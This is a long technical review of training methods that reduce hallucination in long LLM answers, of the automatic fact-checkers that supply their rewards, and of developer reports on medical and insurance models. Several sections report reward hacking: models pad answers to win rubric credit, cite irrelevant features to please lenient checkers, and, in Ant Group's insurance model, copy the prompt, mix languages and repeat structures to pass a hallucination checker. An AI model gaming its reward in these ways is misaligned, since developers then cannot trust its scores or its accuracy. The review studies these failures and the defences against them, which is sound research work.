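|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
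| Refusal training | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| RL, VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Calibration-aware | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Calibration-aware, with distillation | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Refusal training | 26.7 | 25.4 | 24.2 |
| RL, VeriScore reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
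| Calibration-aware | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

Calibration-aware training had the highest precision and combined score for both models. But the RL methods did far worse in this comparison than in the studies that introduced them. Binary RAR left Qwen3-8B's precision in biographies unchanged at about 30%. In the original experiments with the same model, the average numbers of correct and incorrect claims imply a rise from about 29% to 63%. The tests differ in some details, but such a wide gap suggests that the RL methods had less training or poorly chosen settings in the new comparison. The results are therefore good evidence that calibration-aware training works, but only weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned factuality reward.

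The loss of detail is probably also larger than the table shows. The new method made answers 56% to 63% shorter, while recall for Qwen3-8B fell by only three to six points. Recall is capped once an answer reaches a target number of supported claims, so an answer that drops from twice the target to exactly the target keeps the same score. If Qwen3-8B's claims fell in proportion to length, its answers lost more than half their supported claims. Some of the missing text may have been filler, but we can't tell without claim counts.

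The training data combined rewritten answers with reliability labels, and both contributed to the improvement. For Qwen3-14B, the full method raised the average combined score by 5.6 points, compared with 2.3 points for rewritten answers without labels and 0.5 points for labels without rewritten answers. The model also used the labels when writing its answers, which grew longer when the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" and shorter when they did the reverse.

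The best threshold for calling a step reliable was between 0.4 and 0.5, which is low for medical or legal advice. It was this low partly because F1@K, the measure of success, rewards some guesses. A developer who considers errors much worse than omissions would want a higher threshold and would have to accept even shorter answers.

### When the model is confidently wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a false claim can look like knowledge if the model makes it consistently. Suppose a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago 60% of the time and in Honolulu, the right answer, 40% of the time. If training rewards agreement with the majority, the exact solution for RLHF multiplies the odds of "Chicago" by exp(1/β). With β at 0.5, the model then says "Chicago" 92% of the time. If the majority answer had been right, the same training would have removed most of the errors.

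He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed rewards based only on a model's confidence or on agreement between its answers. They found that all such rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences. In their experiments, performance rose and then collapsed, and the timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. Training on small sets of questions avoided collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging more varied answers doesn't displace a wrong majority answer if the encouragement treats all answers alike, because their order of probability stays the same.

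A developer may not notice the collapse, because the training reward can keep rising. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a run in which this happened while the accuracy of majority-vote rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traced the cause to wrong majority labels by showing that performance stayed stable when they were removed from training.

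Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the problem may be milder than in factual writing. Wrong answers to a calculation tend to differ from one another, so few of them match a wrong majority. *Checking the Checkers* gives an example in which only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of rewards were correct. Wrong beliefs about facts often come from common associations or popular myths, so a model is more likely to repeat the same wrong answer.

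The methods for long answers have some protection against reinforcing the base model's mistakes, because they use outside evidence before training. If Wikipedia refutes a claim that the base model keeps making, KLCF's truthfulness model learns to give that claim a low score. Outside evidence similarly helps correct Goodfire's probes and the labels in calibration-aware training. Li and colleagues still accept that KLCF could reinforce the base model's mistakes. The protection extends to new claims only if the model processes its confident errors differently from its correct statements.

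Self-assessment tracks truth in many cases, but it was weakest on medicine and common misconceptions, where errors can be both harmful and persuasive. Zhang and colleagues' tuned model scored pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. It gave the right answer the higher score 85% of the time on everyday common-sense questions, but only 60% of the time on medical exam questions and 59% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Guessing would give 50%. KLCF's truthfulness model for Qwen2.5-14B classified 83% of claims correctly on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims. The base model reached 81% with only a few examples in its prompt, so most of this ability was there before the extra training.

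Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They gave Llama 3 8B and another model about 12,000 short factual prompts and divided the errors into two kinds. In the first, the model relies on a strong but misleading association with the subject, as when it gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace. In the second, it has no such association and makes up a plausible answer. To separate the two kinds, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the prediction changed.

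Detectors based on Llama's internal states or confidence correctly ranked right answers against errors 86% to 93% of the time when the model had filled a gap in its knowledge, but only 48% to 69% of the time when the error came from a misleading association. Training Llama to refuse also worked much better for gaps, with a refusal rate of 82%, compared with 33% for association errors. The activations seem to show mainly whether the model is recalling something, and it recalls a misleading association in much the same way as a fact.

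Association errors were only 16% of Llama's mistakes, so a detector can score well on average and still miss most of them. They were more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers and nearly a third of errors for the most popular subjects, compared with 1% of answers for the most obscure. A model trained to stay within its knowledge may improve most on obscure subjects and least on the topics users ask about most often. However, the answers were one-line completions, and nobody has measured the same split in long answers.

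Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) looks for such cases by rewording prompts that a model answers correctly and checking whether it then hallucinates. Training could in principle correct these errors without teaching the model anything new, but a reward based on certainty would miss them.

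### What abstention costs the reader

Refusing whole questions prevents errors in long answers, but it also withholds correct information. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, refusal training cut Qwen3-8B's recall from 79% to 32%. Measured precision also fell, apparently because a refusal scores zero on both. A reader who asks for a biography usually wants the eight facts in which the model has high confidence, even if it has low confidence in two others.

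Leaving out single claims has a smaller downside, but the reader can't tell that anything is missing. A doctor who asks which drugs interact with a prescription may need the rare interaction that the model was uncertain about more than the well-known ones. If the model drops it, the list still looks complete. The doctor would at least know what to look up if the model hedged or retracted the claim instead.

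*LoVeC* (2025) trains models to state their confidence in each statement of a long answer, on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward compares this confidence with a fact-checker's rating. In a simplified form, with confidence c between 0 and 1 and f equal to 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, it is

f · log c + (1 − f) · log(1 − c)

If a statement is true with probability p, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals p. For a statement with a 70% chance of being true, a stated confidence of 70% gives an average reward of about −0.61, and 95% gives about −0.93. The model can therefore keep a doubtful claim and mark it as doubtful. This helps only readers who notice the number and can check the claim, and it doesn't help with confident errors. Ordinary preference training may also discourage the model from marking doubt, since Hosking and colleagues found that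 raters reported more factual errors in cautious texts.

Looking up a missing fact helps a reader who needs it much more than improving the model's caution does. Luo and colleagues also tested their models with retrieved documents. Access to these documents raised Qwen3-8B's combined score for biographies from 39.9 to 84.4, while calibration-aware training without them raised it to 49.7. With both, the score was 86.5. When a model can search, looking up an uncertain claim is more useful than omitting it.

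## Studies of the automatic checkers that supply the reward

Automatic checkers supply most of the rewards in these experiments and nearly all of the test scores, so their mistakes can distort both the training and the test results. The better checkers agree with people on about 85% to 90% of claims in biographies. They are much worse at finding false claims in medical answers, and training can lead a model to write more of the text they wrongly accept.

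### Agreement with people

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* compared three checkers with human judgments of 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators judged each claim using the whole internet. FActScore agreed with the majority verdict on 70% of claims, SAFE on 84%, and BAFE, the paper's own checker, on 89%. FActScore did worst mainly because it searches only Wikipedia. SAFE took almost half an hour to check an answer, which is far too slow for a reward, while FActScore took 40 seconds.

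The 70% figure is compatible with the error rate of under 2% that Min and colleagues reported for FActScore, because their figure compares a model's overall score from the automated version with its score from human annotators, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are supported, and a checker wrongly rejects 12 of them and wrongly accepts 12 others. It reports the correct precision, 60%, despite misjudging 24 claims. Such a checker can still rank models fairly well, but using it as a reward would push the model the wrong way on those 24 claims.

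The best evidence on VeriScore comes from Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims, about half of which VeriScore had accepted and half rejected. Where the two agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so most of its mistakes were rejections of supported claims. If VeriScore reports a precision of 45%, these rates suggest that the true figure is about 63%. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of claims, which shows that many claims are hard for people to judge.

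These figures imply that VeriScore accepted about 80% of the supported claims in the sample and 6% of the unsupported ones. With an 80% acceptance rate for supported claims, a penalty above 4 would make omitting a claim score better on average than stating it, even when the claim is certainly true.

Medical text is harder to check. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as checkers on 276 medical answers, against a reference based on physicians' true-or-false labels. The models judged short passages without looking anything up. Only about 14% of the passages were false, so a checker that accepted everything would be right about 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used an F1 score for false passages, which combines the share of false passages that a checker flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The best model scored 0.43, while flagging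 every passage would have scored 0.24. A score of 0.43 could mean, for example, that a checker catches 43% of the false passages and that 57% of its flags are wrong.

Even experts struggle to give firm verdicts against which to judge an automatic checker. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, studied how clinical experts check real medical claims from social media. Many claims were too vague to match to clinical trials, and the verdicts were partly subjective. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes a procedure in which fact-checkers label part of a chatbot's answer "no error", "minor", "major" or "needs research", the same categories that medical experts use, then review comments and look for a trusted source as evidence. The "needs research" option is useful because a forced choice between true and false can make a checker look wrong when the truth is uncertain.

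### Mistakes at each stage

A checker can go wrong when it splits an answer into claims, looks for evidence, or compares the claims with the evidence.

Claim extraction is unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. In GRPO, this instability can give two equally good answers different rewards. Two annotators both judged that 24 of the 300 extracted claims were not claims.

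Splitting a sentence into single claims can also remove an error in how the claims are connected. An answer might say that a patient should stop taking a drug because of a high potassium level. The potassium level and the advice may each look reasonable on their own, even if the drug has nothing to do with potassium. When Iqbal and colleagues grouped related clauses into passages by hand, all six models found false information better than they did with single claims. GPT-5.4's score, for example, rose from 0.32 to 0.43. Clearer wording explained only about a quarter of the gain on passages that combined several claims. But when GPT-5.4 extracted the claims and grouped them automatically, four of the six models did worse than with single claims.

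A score can change a lot depending on which evidence the checker uses. Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims from biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web had supported.

Better access to evidence doesn't necessarily improve a checker's judgements. Iqbal and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search the web and the medical database PubMed for up to five rounds, but its score on test passages rose only from 0.491 to 0.497. The score reached 0.552 when the checker gave a verdict only if its confidence was at least 90%, which left 39% of passages unscored. About 5% of the passages were labelled differently as general medical statements than as statements about the patient in question, so a checker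 that sees only the claim can't always judge it correctly.

Differences in scoring can be larger than the effect of training. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods, including FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL and Meta's reward for precision and relevance. None substantially improved on the untrained model in a common test based on VeriScore. But the researchers trained only small add-on sets of weights and ran Meta's method for about a tenth of the published training, so the result doesn't show that the methods fail. They reproduced FLAME's factuality gain with its original 70-billion-parameter model. Still, a gain that one team measures with its own checker and settings may not appear in another team's test.

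### When the evidence is missing

VeriScore accepts a claim only if it finds support, so it rejects true claims when the evidence is missing. The checker used for Binary RAR accepts an answer unless it finds a contradiction, so missing evidence leads it to accept false claims.

The two rules can give very different results. Suppose search results support 55 of 100 claims, contradict 3, and are inconclusive about the other 42. The hallucination rate is then 45% if every claim needs support and 3% if only contradictions count.

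A model trained to make supported claims learns to state mostly well-documented facts and may omit a rare but important side effect. A model trained to avoid contradictions can invent details that nobody has written about. In a legal answer, for example, an invented court case could pass because no document contradicts it. A rule that requires support would reject the invented case, but it would also reject a real ruling that is missing from the database.

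The better rule therefore depends on how complete the evidence is. If a database lists every licensed drug, a drug's absence from it is strong evidence that the drug is unlicensed. But if a search of the web doesn't find an obscure scientist's birthplace, that is only weak evidence that a claim about it is false. A developer could treat missing evidence as a separate verdict with a smaller penalty, but would have to adjust that penalty for each kind of claim.

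### How false acceptances distort a hallucination rate

Suppose a share H of a model's claims is false. A checker accepts a share f of the false claims and rejects a share r of the true ones. The hallucination rate it reports is

reported rate = H(1 − f) + (1 − H)r

The table applies this to a model before training and to two possible results of training. In one, the model becomes more accurate. In the other, it makes as many false claims as before but phrases them in ways the checker accepts.

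| | True hallucination rate | False claims accepted (f) | True claims rejected (r) | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 20% | 10% | 31% |
| Model more accurate | 15% | 20% | 10% | 20.5% |
| Checker fooled | 30% | 55% | 10% | 20.5% |

The reported rate is the same in both cases. If f and r stay constant, the checker underestimates the improvement, reporting a fall of 10.5 points when the true fall is 15. If f rises during training, the checker can report an improvement when there was none. Measuring the checker's accuracy on the original model's answers can't rule this out.

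### A weak checker and a strong one during training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a checker's mistakes change as a model learns from it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A language model checked which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

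These rubrics score general quality as well as facts. In a sample, about half of the weight was for stating particular facts, and most of the rest was for covering topics, listing items, advising the user to see a doctor, or writing clearly. Criteria that required the checker to verify that an answer was correct had only 3.6% of the weight.

The researchers compared a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies judged the same answers by the same rubrics but was not used in training. The main measure was the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. A criterion is newly credited if the training checker accepts it now but did not at the previous test, 25 steps earlier. The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians.

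| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score at start, peak and end | 0.214, 0.293, 0.277 | 0.214, 0.319, 0.316 |

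In the medical run with the weak checker, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, but the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and had fallen to 0.36 by the end. A developer who watched only the training reward would have missed this decline. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

An agreement rate of 83% is compatible with such a high share of wrong credits because the agreement rate covers all criteria in the original model's answers, while the wrong credits come from criteria that the model has just learned to pass. Training reinforces whatever the checker accepts, even when the checker is wrong.

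Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 cases in which checkers wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the credit was for something the answer only implied or left unexplained, and in 29%, it was for a related idea or the right general topic. The weak checker made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were almost the same for both.

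A better checker didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the strong checker, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6 while factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, and the answers became nearly three times as long. Rewarding a model for what it includes can make it less accurate even if the checker applies the rubric well.

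The panel is not a perfect reference either. On answers that medical and science experts had marked, the weak checker scored about 75 and the strong one about 80, where 100 means perfect agreement with the experts. The two checkers differed much more in their agreement with the panel. This may be because the two comparisons used different measures and answers, but the panel may also share tendencies with the strong checker that experts don't have. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training set-up only once.

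### When a program can compute the true reward

Two studies from November 2026 avoid this uncertainty by using artificial tasks with known answers. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, V, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, and a program calculates which of them determined the decision. An explanation earns a high true score if it cites those features and no others. The researchers trained the model with several faulty checkers supplying the reward and recorded its true score, which started at 0.73.

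| Checker used in training | True score after training (each run) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Rewards coverage only | 0.69 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.82 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.64 |
| LLM judge | 0.87 |

The checkers that ignored irrelevant features or rewarded only coverage were too lenient, and the model exploited them by padding its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. The checker that ignored irrelevant features gave a score of 0.94 when the true score was 0.67. Some models similarly add true but irrelevant facts under a factuality reward.

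Frequent random errors reduced the true score just as much, so the results don't show that random errors are harmless. But the model didn't learn a particular trick from them, and the noisy checkers reported scores below the true ones, so they would not have falsely reassured a developer. V and colleagues found that errors towards acceptance did 2.3 times as much damage relative to how often the checker preferred a worse explanation. When they repeated the experiment with different software and models, the checker that ignored irrelevant features lowered the true score in all ten runs. The loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and in seven runs it was clearly larger than chance would explain.

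The pattern of a checker's mistakes can matter more than their number. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer shared by all the problems and another specific to each problem. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when the checker stopped accepting the shared answer and 90.9% when it stopped accepting the problem-specific ones. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38 (95% interval 22 to 55). The checker's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem.

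An error shared across problems does more damage because all the problems train the same network. If a wrong answer is rewarded on every problem, each update makes that answer more likely on all of them, but updates from the other problems make it less likely if it is rewarded on only one. When Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the network on each problem, the final share of wrong answers no longer depended on how many problems had the same wrong answer rewarded.

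These effects will probably not be the same size in prose. Both studies used small models on narrow tasks, and the researchers deliberately built faults into the checkers. A repeated error in the multiplication task is the same two digits each time, whereas in prose it would be a habit, such as using a vague phrase that the checker accepts in any biography. But the general lesson plausibly applies to long answers too. The mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found, such as accepting the right topic in place of the right claim, can occur on almost any prompt, so a model has many chances to learn to exploit them. Fixing one such type of mistake would probably help more than correcting an equal number of unrelated errors in the evidence.

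### Defences and how well they work

The simplest defence is to evaluate the model with a different checker from the one used in training. Chen and colleagues at Meta did this only in part. They used VeriScore for both, but ran it with Llama-3.1-8B in training and the stronger GPT-4o in the final evaluation. A different judge may still share some weaknesses, since the weak and strong checkers in the rubric experiments made the same kinds of mistakes. A more independent test would also use different evidence and divide the text differently.

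Developers can also test a checker before training starts. V and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and counted how often each checker ranked the worse of two higher. The checker that ignored irrelevant features made this mistake 21% of the time. The LLM judge made it 9% of the time and erred slightly towards rejection, and training against it did no measurable harm. For factual prose, a developer could pair accurate answers with versions that contain irrelevant facts, vague claims or invented claims that are hard to disprove.

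Mahmoud and colleagues tested a warning sign that doesn't require a second checker. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak checkers, the probabilities stopped converging around when the panel's reward peaked, while the training reward continued to rise. The method would need adapting for a reward that only counts supported claims, because that reward has no list of criteria.

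Span-level detectors mark the exact words that a source doesn't support, which would let a developer penalise only those words. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, trained detectors on summaries, answers and descriptions of data in which people had marked the hallucinated text. Their results, averaged over the three tasks, were:

| Detector | Hallucinated text found | Marked text that was hallucinated | F1 |
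|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 30% | 42 |
| o3 | 63% | 43% | 51 |
| RL4HS, 14 billion parameters | 56% | 61% | 58 |

Su and colleagues' own detector, RL4HS, beat much larger general models but still missed 44% of the hallucinated text. If a reward penalised the text that GPT-5 flagged, 70% of the penalised text would be supported. Su and colleagues tested these systems as detectors and did not use them to train a writing model.

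The reward in RL4HS also favoured reporting no hallucinations. A detector got the full reward for correctly reporting that a text had none, but rarely got it when it had to find the exact hallucinated words. Under ordinary GRPO, it learned to report fewer hallucinations and missed more of them. After the training signal from texts without hallucinations was halved, the smaller, seven-billion-parameter detector found 51% of the hallucinated text, up from 47%, but 63% of the text it marked was hallucinated, down from 65%.

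Checks by people during training can catch mistakes that the automatic systems share. In the worked example, both trained models have a reported hallucination rate of 20.5%, but among the claims that the checker accepted, about 4% are false for the more accurate model and 21% for the one that fooled the checker. A person who checked 100 accepted claims from each model should see a clear difference.

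Such checks need not cost much. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography of about 26 to 41 claims, so checking 100 claims at that rate would cost roughly $10 to $15. A developer could afford to repeat this throughout training, with fresh claims from many different answers each time. Physicians and lawyers would charge far more. Human checkers would also need better evidence than the automatic checker has, or they would miss the same errors.

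## Developers' reports from medical, insurance and general-purpose models

Most of the training experiments described so far used small open models, but companies that deploy models have reported results for much larger ones. Two Chinese companies, Baichuan and Ant Group, explain how they penalised unsupported claims in a medical model and an insurance model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results for their general assistants but say much less about which part of the training produced them.

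### A penalty that waits for a good answer

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 235-billion-parameter model for medical consultations and health advice. Its predecessor, Baichuan-M2, was trained with rubrics. Once M2 met the common criteria, training for the last few points led it to add rarer clinical details, which made hallucination more likely. M3's reward therefore combines a rubric score with a fact check.

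For the rubric score, an LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion (a = 1) or not (a = 0). Each criterion has a weight w between −10 and 10, with negative weights for things the answer should avoid:

task reward = (Σ wᵢaᵢ − sum of the negative weights) / Σ |wᵢ|

The result always lies between 0 and 1.

For the factual check, a model with eight billion parameters splits the answer into claims. A second model searches sources such as clinical guidelines and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. The first model found about 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found, so the rest never reached the checker. To save time, the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for claims with nearly the same meaning. By late in training, about 80% of claims matched a stored verdict. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the system may treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent.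 This is a serious weakness in medicine because a claim with the wrong dose could receive the verdict for the correct dose.

The simplest penalty would be proportional to the share of claims that are unsupported. A model can reduce that share by padding its answer with true but trivial statements, or by giving short, cautious answers. Dou and colleagues try to prevent both:

1. They group claims with similar meanings and keep one representative from each group.
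2. They give each representative a salience weight s, its highest similarity in meaning to any sentence in the answer.
3. They compute the factuality reward as −(Σ s over refuted and uncertain claims) / (Σ s over all claims).
4. They add this to the task reward, multiplied by a factor λ that depends on the task reward itself.

The formulas for the last step are

total reward = task reward + λ × factuality reward

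λ = σ(10 × (task reward − 0.85) / 0.2)

where σ is the logistic function. The factor is below 1% when the task reward is 0.75, 50% at 0.85, and above 99% at 0.95. The model can thus learn to give a useful answer before it faces the full penalty for errors.

Suppose an answer about a drug makes ten claims. The evidence supports eight, refutes the stated dose, and is inconclusive about a passing remark. A plain count gives a hallucination rate of 20%. If the model restates one true claim in five other ways, the plain rate falls to 2 out of 15, or about 13%, although the dose is still wrong. Grouping merges the restatements, so ten claims remain. If each true claim has a salience weight of 0.8, the dose 0.9 and the remark 0.5, the factuality reward is

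−(0.9 + 0.5) / (8 × 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.5) = −0.18

The total reward then depends on how well the answer does on the rubric:

| Task reward | λ | Penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.014 | 0.786 |
| 0.85 | 0.500 | 0.090 | 0.760 |
| 0.90 | 0.924 | 0.166 | 0.734 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.178 | 0.772 |

With these errors, the total falls as the task reward rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and an answer that scores 0.80 on the rubric gets a higher total than one that scores 0.95. The model could therefore gain by being slightly less complete. Under the formula, the total falls around a task reward of 0.85 whenever the weighted share of unsupported claims exceeds 8%. The model would gain more by correcting the errors, because an answer without errors keeps its whole task reward, but leaving out something the rubric asks for may be easier. It is unclear how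 much this matters in practice.

The salience weights are also a doubtful guide to medical importance. Dou and colleagues want the penalty to fall mainly on core diagnostic statements, but the formula only compares a claim with the sentences around it. A trivial claim that fills a short sentence probably gets a weight near 1, while a dose in a long sentence with several other facts gets less. Grouping doesn't prevent padding with new trivial facts, because they form groups of their own. Because grouping relies on similarity of meaning, it could also merge two different doses, as the stored verdicts can.

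### What the penalty changed

Dou and colleagues compared M3 with a version trained without the factuality reward. Both models answered HealthBench questions without access to search. The last column counts an uncertain claim as half an error, which gives their headline rate of 3.5%.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |
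| M3 without factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

The factuality reward cut refuted claims by 48% and uncertain ones by 43%, but lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. M3 had a lower weighted rate than GPT-5.2 but slightly more refuted claims, so which model did better depends on how heavily uncertain claims are weighted.

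HealthBench rewards completeness, so the small fall suggests that M3 did not improve mainly by saying less, though some detail may have been lost. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI deducts 2.99 points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. At that rate, a fall of 1.1 points corresponds to about 180 characters. Counting the supported claims in each version's answers would show more reliably whether detail was lost.

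The test uses a stricter form of the training checker. GPT-5 extracts the claims, and the checker runs a new search for each one instead of using stored verdicts. This should expose false claims that the smaller claim splitter missed or that inherited the wrong verdict. However, the checker still judges evidence the same way, so a phrasing that led it to a wrong verdict during training could do so again in the test.

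In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an intermediate version of the model with three rewards. With the rubric alone, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the hallucination rate rose to 8%. Adding a plain penalty of fixed strength lowered the rate but severely damaged the model's medical reasoning. With the full method, the rate fell to about 3.5% and the score stayed around 0.665. This is good evidence that rewarding completeness alone can increase hallucination, and that a plain fixed penalty can make a medical model too cautious. But the researchers tested the grouping, the weights and the variable factor together, so it isn't clear which helped.

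### Errors the model could have avoided

Dou and colleagues also used knowledge probes, which compare the claims a model writes with what it appears to have learned. After training with the factuality reward, 88.3% of M3's supported claims and 44.9% of its refuted claims agreed with its internal knowledge. The latter share was higher than before training. The researchers conclude that training mainly removed errors on points where the model had learned the right answer but wrote something else. This fits the experiments with Binary RAR, in which biographies lost many false claims but gained hardly any true ones.

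The developers also call the remaining errors predominantly "honest", meaning that the model repeats something false that it has learned. The figures don't quite support this, because fewer than half of the refuted claims fully agreed with the model's knowledge. Refuted claims made up 2.45% of the total, so about 1.1% of all claims were false and matched what the model had learned, while about 1.35% were false and at least partly conflicted with it. If the probes are right, more training of the same kind could still remove some of that 1.35%, but correcting the other 1.1% would require new data or a search.

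### Scoring rules that change during training

Medical experts helped with the rubrics, whereas the physicians who worked on emergency discharge notes corrected the model's drafts. In Baichuan's earlier work, the criteria depended only on the question and never changed. The model could therefore learn what they rewarded, and it began to produce long answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details.

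For M3, the researchers kept a fixed core of criteria and added others based on the model's answers. An automatic system looked for answers that scored well but had hidden defects, and drafted criteria to penalise them. Experts then checked whether each new criterion was clear and consistent with principles such as putting safety first. The researchers used a new criterion only if the model often violated it, and retired it once violations had almost disappeared.

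Reviewing draft rules should take experts less time than marking thousands of answers, and one rule can correct the same behaviour across many topics. However, the approach finds only the defects that the automatic system detects. Retiring a rule also removes the training pressure against the old behaviour, which could return until someone reinstates the rule. The researchers did not separately measure how much the changing rules reduced hallucination.

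### Asking the patient instead of guessing

In a consultation, a model that lacks a fact can ask for it, which is often better than either guessing or leaving the subject out. Dou and colleagues trained M3 to take a patient's history in this way, and their results offer some evidence about where to place a penalty in a long text. They scored each whole conversation and multiplied the score by a factor γ for any turn with a fault. The advantage of turn j was

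Aⱼ = (γⱼ × conversation reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a conversation has a reward of 0.8, and the rewards in its group have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A turn without faults has an advantage of +1. A turn with a minor fault (γ = 0.9) has an advantage of +0.2, and one that repeats an earlier question (γ = 0.1) has an advantage of −6.2. Training therefore discourages the repeated question without discouraging the good questions around it.

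When the researchers penalised repetition in single turns, the model repeated itself less and its questions still followed each other logically. When they penalised it across the whole conversation instead, repetition also fell, but the questions followed each other much less logically. This result may not carry over to false claims, because repetition is a different fault from hallucination and much easier to locate. It is consistent, though, with the experiments that penalised individual false claims or sentences instead of whole answers.

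### Four penalties for an insurance model

An insurance assistant that invents policy terms can create legal liability for the company. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* describes INS-S1, Ant Group's family of insurance models with 32 and 235 billion parameters. Part of its reward came from the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a checker from Vectara that tests whether a source document implies everything in a summary.

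The model repeatedly found ways to satisfy the reward without writing better answers, and the researchers added a penalty each time:

| Version | New penalty | How the model responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content the source doesn't support | It copied the prompt word for word |
| 2 | Long sequences of words shared with the prompt | It mixed Chinese and English |
| 3 | Mixing languages | It repeated the same structures |
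| 4 | Repetitive patterns | No further problem reported |

The reward explains each of these responses. A source always supports an exact copy of itself. Replacing some Chinese words with English ones breaks up the matching sequences but keeps the meaning, so the text can still pass HHEM. A person reading the output would quickly notice any of these tricks, which is presumably how the researchers found them. A summary that omits an exclusion from an insurance policy is harder to catch, because it would read well and incur none of the four penalties. The lack of a fifth reported problem is therefore only weak evidence that the reward had no loopholes left.

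The final 32-billion-parameter model had an HHEM hallucination rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B, the model it started from. Its general abilities hardly changed. It scored slightly higher on two mathematics tests and slightly lower on four tests of programming, instruction following and knowledge. The largest drop was 1.8 points.

The 0.6% hallucination rate is biased because HHEM produced both the rate and part of the reward. The rate covers only texts based on a supplied document, and a very short summary can score well on it. The last two limits matter for an assistant that answers customers' questions about insurance claims and cover.

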